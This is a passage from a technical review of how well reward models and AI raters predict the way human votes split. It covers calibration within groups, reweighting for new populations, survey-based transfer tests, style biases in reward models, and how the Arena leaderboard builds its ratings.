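| Untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Reinforcement learning reduces squared error the most for both models, but temperature scaling alone achieves about four fifths of that reduction for Gemma and two thirds for Qwen. This fits the cyberbullying results, though training on shares adds more here. For Gemma, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than either kind of training, but squared error is the better measure because ECE here rewards confidence in the majority.

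Some of the extra improvement comes from learning which response usually wins, since agreement with the majority rose by 6 points for Gemma and 12 for Qwen. The team did not include a rater trained on majority labels and then calibrated, so they could not isolate the effect of the vote shares.

Automated raters often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. Untrained Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this figure to 90%, while temperature scaling left it unchanged because it never alters which response is rated higher.

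Another AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than people, supplied the labels while playing one of seven characters, such as an everyday user, a safety advocate or someone who likes short answers. The vote shares therefore describe an invented population whose members differ in ways the researchers chose.

Li and colleagues tested the raters on human judgments, but not on whether they could predict how people split on a given comparison. On PandaLM, a dataset with three annotators per comparison, the Gemma rater trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. In another test, the raters predicted how often people would prefer one chatbot to another across 900 prompts. People preferred the first chatbot 43% of the time, and the closest prediction was 37%. An overall rate can be nearly right even if the predictions for individual prompts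 are far off.

### Calibration over whole rankings

As the alternative grant populations showed, a model can predict every pairwise vote correctly and still be wrong about people's rankings. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define separate kinds of calibration for pairs, top choices and full rankings. They prove that calibration on full rankings implies the other two, but not the reverse.

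One of their counterexamples uses the three responses from the grant example. Suppose a population divides evenly among the six possible rankings, so that every pair splits 50 to 50. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to N over M over G, 1/3 to the exact reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four rankings. The model also predicts a 50 to 50 split on every pair, but it predicts that only one person in six ranks M first, when the true figure is one in three.

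Thies and colleagues also tested several ranking models on two real datasets, one of film ratings and one of people's views of six German political parties. A method that predicted each pair separately was well calibrated on pairs. When they summarized the same predictions with one score per item, as a Bradley-Terry model does, the results were poorly calibrated. The Bradley-Terry fit to the grant votes is also poorly calibrated.

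They then measured the ECE of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Better-calibrated models were generally more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and noticing off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Every question has a correct answer, so the test measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is well calibrated on it could still give a 95% chance that a person prefers a response when only 80% of people do.

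ECE becomes less informative as the number of ranked items grows. Fifteen films have more than a trillion possible rankings, so each ranking has a tiny predicted probability and a tiny absolute error, even if the model is poor. Thies and colleagues suggest checking calibration on pairs first and moving on to longer rankings only if the model passes.

### Calibration within groups

Errors can cancel between groups of people as well as between items. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey example from the first section, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose one of two answers, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Total variation is therefore zero overall but ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 within each group.

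The overall share is an average of the group shares $q_g$, weighted by each group's fraction $w_g$ of the population. If $p_g$ is the prediction for group $g$, the overall prediction is correct whenever

$$\sum_g w_g\,(p_g - q_g) = 0$$

In the survey example, the two terms are −0.3 and +0.3. Calibration within groups is stricter because it requires each $p_g$ to match its $q_g$.

A model that doesn't know which group a person belongs to must give everyone the same prediction. In the grant example, a prediction that 80% will prefer N to G matches the overall population exactly. But all high-income students prefer N and no low-income students do, so the total variation is 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Changing the prediction only shifts error from one group to the other, because the two errors always add up to 1. This limit explains why, on the irony data, training on vote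 shares improved the fit to both men's and women's judgments without narrowing the gap between them.

Measuring calibration within groups takes more data than measuring it overall. A panel of ten students would include about two from low-income families. If a group is evenly split on a question, two votes give a noise floor of 0.25 on the Brier score, compared with 0.05 for ten votes. Even a perfect model would therefore score much worse on the smaller group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting each group's score with its size and the uncertainty in its shares. To compare groups of different sizes, a researcher would also have to subtract each group's noise floor from its score.

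## Whether calibration survives a change of setting

The calibration results so far come from test data that closely resembles the training data. In real use, users differ from paid annotators, they ask new questions, and the trained system writes responses that no annotator has seen. A model that predicted vote shares accurately on the test data may be badly wrong under these conditions.

### Four kinds of change

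An overall vote share is an average of the shares within groups, weighted by each group's size. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the groups must not overlap and must together include everyone. They also let the weights depend on the question. If 20% of a college's students have low incomes, low-income students could easily make up more than 20% of those who ask how to pay for college.

Four things can change between training and use. If different people judge, the groups' weights change, and sometimes the preferences within groups do too. Users may ask new questions, or the system may have to compare new responses. And if developers collect judgments in a new way, the recorded votes can change even if people's preferences don't.

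| What changes | What a single score needs | What a distributional model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The same average preferences, or a refit on reweighted votes | Parts that match real groups, stable preferences within them, and the new weights |
| What people ask | Score gaps that still match vote shares on new prompts | The same for every part, and weights that suit the new prompts |
| Which responses people compare | The old mix of pairs, or votes that one set of scores can fit exactly | Parts that each rank the new responses correctly |
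| How developers collect judgments | A new estimate of how reliably votes follow scores | A new estimate of how often votes misreport preferences |

New comparisons can cause errors even if the population stays the same. In the grant example, the Bradley-Terry fit is right about N's average vote share, but if the chatbot later chooses only between N and G, the fit predicts 87.5% for N instead of the correct 80%. The set of two reward functions, one for each income group, is right for any mix of these pairs.

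Training against a reward model makes this problem worse because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be about 1.17 points above the average. The reward model will therefore predict that 76% of people prefer that response to a typical one, when the true share is 50%. Using a set of reward functions offers little protection if they all learned the same errors from the same data.

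A change in how people vote can be easier to correct. If a fifth of the votes in a new round of data collection are coin tosses, a response that would have received 80% of the votes receives 74%. Temperature scaling can roughly correct a single-score model for this change, and a developer can correct a set's predictions by mixing in the same fraction of coin tosses. Both corrections require some votes from the new setting.

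### A college with more low-income students

Suppose the chatbot moves to a college where 60% of students have low incomes, and each income group votes as before. G (which explains the grant) now beats both M (which mentions it) and N (which omits it) by 60 to 40. M also beats N by 60 to 40.

| Model | G over N | M over N | G over M | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True vote share | 60% | 60% | 60% | |
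| Old Bradley-Terry fit | 12.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 0.146 |
| Old two-function set | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Bradley-Terry, refitted to reweighted votes | 63% | 57% | 57% | 0.001 |
| Two-function set with new weights | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The old set was perfectly calibrated at the first college, but at the second it does slightly worse than the old Bradley-Terry fit. Keeping the distribution helps only after someone updates the weights.

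A developer can also adapt the single-score model if the original data recorded each student's income. The standard method in survey research is post-stratification, which Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply to annotators. Each person in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ its share of the annotators. Here high-income students get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and low-income students get 0.6/0.2 = 3. Refitting Bradley-Terry to the weighted votes removes nearly all of its error. The price is precision. Since a few people now carry most of the weight, 1,000 weighted votes are only about as informative as 500 ordinary ones.

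Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from knowing who voted and who will use the system. The set has the smaller advantages of needing no retraining and being able to match all three votes exactly. Temperature scaling alone would not correct the old Bradley-Terry fit, since the closest it could get to 60% for G is 50%.

New weights also work only if the set contains the right reward functions. The five rankings in the section on sets of reward functions matched the first college's votes perfectly, but no weights can make them match the second college's. None of the five puts both M above N and G above M, so the predicted shares for those two preferences can't add up to more than 100%, while the second college's true shares add up to 120%.

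Preferences within groups can also change. If a quarter of the low-income students at the new college were ineligible for the grant and voted as high-income students do, G would get 45% against N, while the reweighted set would still predict 60%.

A developer who doesn't know the new students' incomes could estimate the weights from new votes. With the two-function set, the share of students who prefer G to N is the weight of the low-income function. A hundred votes would be enough to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. Votes on a second pair would help the developer check whether the two functions still describe the population.

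### Changing who judges

Eckman and colleagues tested reweighting in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They invented two equally common types of annotator. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount.

The balanced dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. Two unbalanced datasets had three labels per tweet from the strict type and more from the lenient type, six in one dataset and nine in the other. With nine lenient and three strict labels, and a 30-point difference from the real annotators, the average label is about 15 points too low. In a fourth dataset, the team corrected the six-to-three imbalance by copying the strict annotators' labels.

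Classifiers trained on the unbalanced data predicted the share of "offensive" labels less accurately, and their error grew as the two types moved further apart. Copying the labels brought the error back to about the level of classifiers trained on the balanced data. Accuracy at predicting a yes-or-no label was similar for all four datasets, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the larger error in the predicted share.

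The results for hate speech were less clear. Only about 17% of the hate speech labels were positive, and copying didn't improve calibration across all tweets, although it seemed to help on contested ones. By design, the simulation also met the main conditions for reweighting, since the researchers knew the population shares and kept each type's behaviour the same.

The irony dataset from the previous section records annotators' gender, so it allows a test with real groups. Men and women called about the same share of items ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. Some of those differences would arise by chance because the panels were small. Bisharat and colleagues compared each model's predictions with men's and women's votes separately, using the Brier score (lower is better).

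| Model | Men's votes | Women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same model, calibrated to vote shares | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

The model trained on vote shares outperformed the calibrated model by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. Both gains were statistically significant, but the gap between the groups stayed at about 0.04. Neither model has parts that a developer could reweight by gender. Some of the gap may come from a higher noise floor for women's votes.

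In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of annotators affects a trained chatbot. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs about gender-related topics, so differences between groups are unlikely to come from differences in topic.

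Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than how far apart the ratings were on the scale.

The team then fine-tuned seven language models separately on equal amounts of feedback from each group. On average, models trained on women's feedback had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white and Black participants' feedback differed by 0.046.

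These results are good evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the outputs. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but testing transfer would have required women to judge the models trained on men's feedback, and men to judge those trained on women's.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts general-purpose reward models to particular countries by fine-tuning them on PRISM judgments from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. One version trains on all of a country's judgments, and another uses the general model to select those that seem specific to that country. If the selection favours judgments that the general model gets wrong, it will also favour careless ones, which are common enough in PRISM to matter. The method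 needs judgments from each target country, so it tests adaptation rather than whether an unchanged model stays calibrated. All the reward models give a single score.

A developer can also adapt to individual annotators. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a reward model fitted to pooled votes describes an average annotator who may not resemble anyone in the data. It gives each annotator a personal shift and scale, then pulls these estimates toward the average to prevent extreme values for people with few judgments. This can correct for someone who rates more generously than others, but it can't represent a low-income student at the first college, whose whole ranking is the reverse of the majority's, unless the scale can be negative.

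### Changing how people give judgments

In separate experiments, Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale and the way they combined ratings. Training on five-point ratings lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242 from its level before fine-tuning. When they collapsed the same ratings to three levels, the score fell by 0.225, and when they collapsed them to yes or no, it fell by 0.198. Coarser ratings therefore modestly weakened the effect of training.

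The way the team handled disagreement made a larger difference. Each response had about three ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging, which produces a single number, worked almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against majority voting than for keeping a distribution. Using only unanimous ratings probably worked poorly because people disagreed in about 85% of cases, which left little data.

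Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because a model could become less toxic than its users want, or match one group's standards while fitting another's less well. The team changed the annotators in one experiment and the handling of disagreement in another, so the study can't show whether keeping disagreement helps when the annotators change.

Filtering the data can also change how much each group's judgments count. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* dropping annotators whose answers are too inconsistent, or giving their judgments less weight in the loss. If inconsistency is more common in one group, perhaps because its members are working in a second language, either method will reduce that group's share of the votes. Developers should therefore calculate population weights after filtering.

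### New questions and new surveys

Opinion surveys provide some of the best evidence on transfer because they report the full split of answers for defined populations. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey. The models learned to predict what share of a group chose each answer, given the question and a description of the group, such as people living in the southern United States.

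They tested the models on questions from other waves of the same panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which another organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B.

| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Untrained model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
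| Trained model | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| A fresh sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

In both tests, the trained model's error was a little under 60% of the error from treating every answer as equally likely. Switching to another organization's survey therefore seems to have reduced the model's accuracy very little. But both surveys represent the US population, so the switch mainly changed the questions and the way people answered them.

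The trained model also did well on groups it had not seen in training. For age groups, it closed an average of 45% of the gap between the untrained model's error and the survey's sampling error, compared with 47% for the groups in its training data. Its predictions also varied with education level in roughly the way real answers do, although the training data included only two of the six levels.

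One baseline, Modular Pluralism, combines several language models trained on text from different communities. It was better than the untrained model at predicting a group's most popular answer, cutting the error rate from 73% to 56%. But its predicted shares had a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, much worse than giving every answer the same probability. Getting better at predicting the most popular answer therefore doesn't guarantee better predicted shares on new questions. However, the two methods differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of training on distributions.

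In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on World Values Survey data from 46 countries and one set of questions, then tested them on other countries, other questions, or both. As a control, they replaced the country named in the prompt with a random one. The table shows how closely the predictions of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, matched the real answers, where 1 means identical.

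| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country | Trained, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries not in training, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries not in training, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

New questions were a much bigger problem for this model than new countries. On new questions, it did as well for the African countries as for familiar countries. The other three Llama models showed the same pattern, scoring about 0.09 lower on new questions than on familiar questions for the African countries. The three Qwen models did not, and two of them did slightly better on the new questions, so the pattern may depend on the model.

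The control suggests the models mostly learned how people in general answer. In the African countries, about three quarters of the improvement on familiar questions remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Cao and colleagues found that predictions varied less between countries than real answers did, and caution against using such models in place of surveys. A model like this could look well calibrated in a typical country and still predict poorly in one with unusual opinions.

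Tests across languages can be misleading because translating the data doesn't change whose preferences it records. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests reward models trained on English comparisons from three Reddit forums. The researchers machine-translated the test comparisons into Korean, Thai and Chinese but kept the original labels. The reward models picked the preferred response 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the base language model. Some of what they learned therefore carries over to other languages, but the test doesn't show whether Korean speakers would have preferred the same responses.

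*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses that question more directly. It finds that reward models judging culture-specific responses rely partly on spurious correlations. It also reports that training a model to write out suitable cultural criteria before choosing raised performance by more than 10% on average over the base model. The training rewards correct choices, so it doesn't teach the model how opinion divides within a culture.

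### New responses

Reward models can learn to use a response's style as a proxy for its quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

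Four reward models disagreed with the majority of the three judges on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the models' choices had a correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated features, while people's choices had a correlation of −0.12. The models probably learned this preference from their training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, perhaps because it was also better in other ways. The reward models then favoured lists and similar features even when nothing else had improved.

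Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement miscalibration, but they compared the models with majority verdicts, not vote shares. With only three judges, even a model that always picked the population's favourite would sometimes appear wrong. Totals can also mislead, since the reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs.

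The team then retrained the models on new comparisons in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the correction went too far. A set of reward functions trained on the original data would probably have needed the same retraining, since most of them could have learned the same shortcuts.

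In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on datasets they had not been trained on. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B models trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
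| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was almost 12 points less accurate than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all six datasets and two model families, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average. The average drop was about 8 points for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, so the two kinds of judgment may transfer very differently.

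The study's main subject is whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. The strong model lost only another 1.2 points on new datasets when the weaker model's labels replaced the datasets' own. A method that keeps the strong model's internal representations close to their starting point reduced this extra loss to 0.2. Changing datasets therefore caused a much larger loss than the weaker labels did, and the method left most of that larger loss in place.

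These datasets differ in response length and in how preferences were labelled. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators for each pair of responses, Anthropic Helpful has simple choices, and UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences.

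A model that is less accurate in a new setting is probably poorly calibrated there, but accuracy alone doesn't measure calibration. If the HelpSteer3 model were well calibrated on its own dataset and equally confident on Anthropic Helpful, it would be overconfident there by 18 percentage points. But it may be less confident on unfamiliar responses, and Le and colleagues report only accuracy.

### Comparing the two approaches under the same change

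| Study | Measures predicted shares? | Compares single-score and distributional models under the same change? |
|---|---|---|
| Eckman and colleagues | Yes | No, the same classifier with different training data |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Yes | Partly, but both groups of judges were in the training data |
| Ali and colleagues | No | No, annotators and handling of disagreement vary separately |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes | Partly, but Modular Pluralism differs in more than its training target |
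| Cao and colleagues | Yes | No, trained and untrained models |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | No | No, single-score reward models and AI judges |
| Le and colleagues | No | No, single-score models only |

None of these studies compares the vote shares predicted by a calibrated single-score reward model and a distributional one in the same new setting. The closest comparison, on the irony data, found a small advantage for training on vote shares, but it used short texts and groups already in the training data.

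A better experiment would ask two populations to judge the same responses to the same prompts. It would need at least three responses per prompt, to give a set of reward functions a chance to do better than a single score, and a record of who cast each vote. Researchers would train four models on the first population:

- a Bradley-Terry model fitted to soft labels and then calibrated
- the same model refitted with the second population's weights
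- a set of reward functions with its original weights
- the same set with new weights

They would then change the judges, the prompts, the responses and the voting procedure one at a time, and finally all together. The new responses should include some written by a language model trained against each reward model. Every method should get the same number of votes from the new setting, for instance none, 100 or 1,000, since a set whose weights must be fitted to new votes should be compared with a single-score model recalibrated on the same votes.

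The experiment would need a large sample, because in the grant example the refitted Bradley-Terry model and the reweighted set differ by only about 3 percentage points on each pair. Detecting that difference on one pair would take roughly 1,000 votes. PRISM has annotators from many countries, but they mostly judged responses in their own conversations. People from two countries rarely judged the same pair, so the experiment would probably need new data.

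## Rankings of AI systems built from human votes

Public leaderboards use people's votes to rank whole AI systems instead of single responses. People who consult a ranking often ask different questions from the people who voted, so, as with reward models, the results may not transfer to their questions.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and was later called LMArena until January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

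### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". The names appear after the vote. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*.

The operators then clean the data. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a cap on copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter that excludes conversations in which the user tries to identify the model.

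Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives extra appearances for new and leading models as an example.

The site rates models with a Bradley-Terry fit, which here scores whole models rather than individual responses. It originally used Elo, a chess system that updates ratings after every game. It switched in December 2023 because fitting all the votes together gave much more stable ratings, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Ratings still use the Elo scale, on which a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

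Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to votes on pairs of models that rarely meet. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. The weights can correct for how often pairs meet, but not for who votes or what they ask. If every pair has met and carries equal weight, the Borda theorem also applies, and the leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. A model's position can therefore depend on which other models are in the data.

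In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on data released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1,124 points and the tenth model has 1,061. At that gap, Gemini would win only about 59% of votes between the two. Each rating also has a 95% confidence interval. For Grok 4, which ranks third with 1,093 points, the interval runs from 1,078 to 1,108.

Arena also reports a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Among these ten models, Grok 4's spread runs from 2 to 8. The spread covers only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. If Arena's visitors ask unusual questions, more votes will narrow the interval around a rating that still may not apply to people who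 ask different ones.

### Adjusting for style

People tend to prefer long, heavily formatted responses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separate this effect from the rest of a model's rating by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

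Here $\beta$ is a model's score, $\ell$ is the length of its response, and $\gamma$ measures how much each style feature affects votes. The other features count headings, bold text and lists, but length affected votes most. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports similar effects on a rival leaderboard. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than their competitor won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

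The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if both responses had the same style. But longer responses may also be better, and the Arena team acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The unadjusted ranking may be more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot, because they will get its responses at their actual length.

### How the mix of prompts changes the order

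Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of general ones. If a fraction $c$ of prompts are about coding, X wins $0.7c + 0.4(1-c)$ of the votes.

| Coding prompts | X's share of votes | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 44% | Y |
| 30% | 49% | Y |
| 60% | 58% | X |

The order flips when coding makes up a third of prompts, although neither the models nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

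The shares in the first two rows are realistic. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found that about 30% of prompts concerned programming and software development. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard. X and Y could therefore be almost tied on one site and clearly separated on the other.

Jung and colleagues also found over 1,000 prompts that were just greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, even though the responses often barely differed. Another 205 prompts were versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular test question.

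Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats include more coding and harder prompts. Arena corrected the new votes for bias toward the response on the left and toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. The changelog describes no correction for the new mix of prompts.

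Retiring models makes this worse, because a retired model keeps its results from old prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from one kind to the other halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the final order of all four changed. Giving rare pairs more weight can't fully solve the problem, since the retired model has no results under the new conditions.

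### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

Singh and colleagues mainly criticize private testing, which let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only one. Meta tested 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Every score includes some luck, so the best of many scores is likely to be too high. Most of the authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

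*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree about how much testing many versions raises the best rating. The paper's simulation suggests a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average.

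Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from the difference.

Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but comparing versions on Arena finds the one its visitors like best on the prompts they ask. For example, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

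The second criticism is that some companies' models appear far more often than others'. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. More appearances give a company more prompts and votes to learn from. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

LMArena also disputes the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models, and says the share of open models is 40.9%. The gap seems to come mostly from different definitions. Singh and colleagues put models that have public weights but aren't fully open source in a separate group, and the two groups together make up 38.6%.

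Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a small model with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not people, decided the Arena-Hard results. The experiment is good evidence that a company can tailor a model to Arena's prompts, but weaker evidence about how much the model's public rating would rise.

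Arena has since begun to keep a public list of retired models and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after its release. The new votes remove the advantage of choosing a version that scored well by luck, but not the advantage of choosing one that suits Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Under the current policy, companies can still test several versions and withdraw them.

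### Who votes

Scale AI limits voting to verified users and reports their demographics. Their median age is 31, 88.6% have a college degree, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. The skew toward younger voters matters more because age groups disagree about which models are best.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested this with HUMAINE, a leaderboard that recruits voters by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the United States and Britain. The 23,404 voters compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's score for a given voter is its general score plus an adjustment for each of the voter's three characteristics. The published ranking weights these adjustments to match census data.

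| Voters grouped by | Average change from a model's overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The most striking example is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain among those aged 55 and over. The difference between the two countries in the older group suggests that country also matters, though the study gives no average change for country.

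Changes in rank can exaggerate differences in opinion. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small shift in score could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall with a probability of 95.6% and also came first among older voters in both countries. Age therefore seems to affect the order of the other models more than it affects which model comes first.

The results also depend on what voters judge. Only 10% of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety. A high overall rating is therefore little evidence that people found a model more trustworthy.

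### Ratings for individual prompts

Separate rankings for each kind of prompt need a lot of data. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, note that requests about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect about a million votes in total.

Their alternative is a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 AI models. It was trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and can use votes on similar prompts when a topic is rare. On 41,507 new votes, the ordinary leaderboard predicted outcomes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the prompt-specific scores improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

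The method can also rank models for any collection of prompts, such as a company's past requests. It predicts the win rate for each pair of models on each prompt, averages these over the collection, and fits one set of scores to the averages. If 60% of the company's prompts were about coding, the average for X and Y would be the 58% in the table above. The ranking accounts for the company's prompts, but it still reflects the preferences of Arena's voters rather than those of the company's users.

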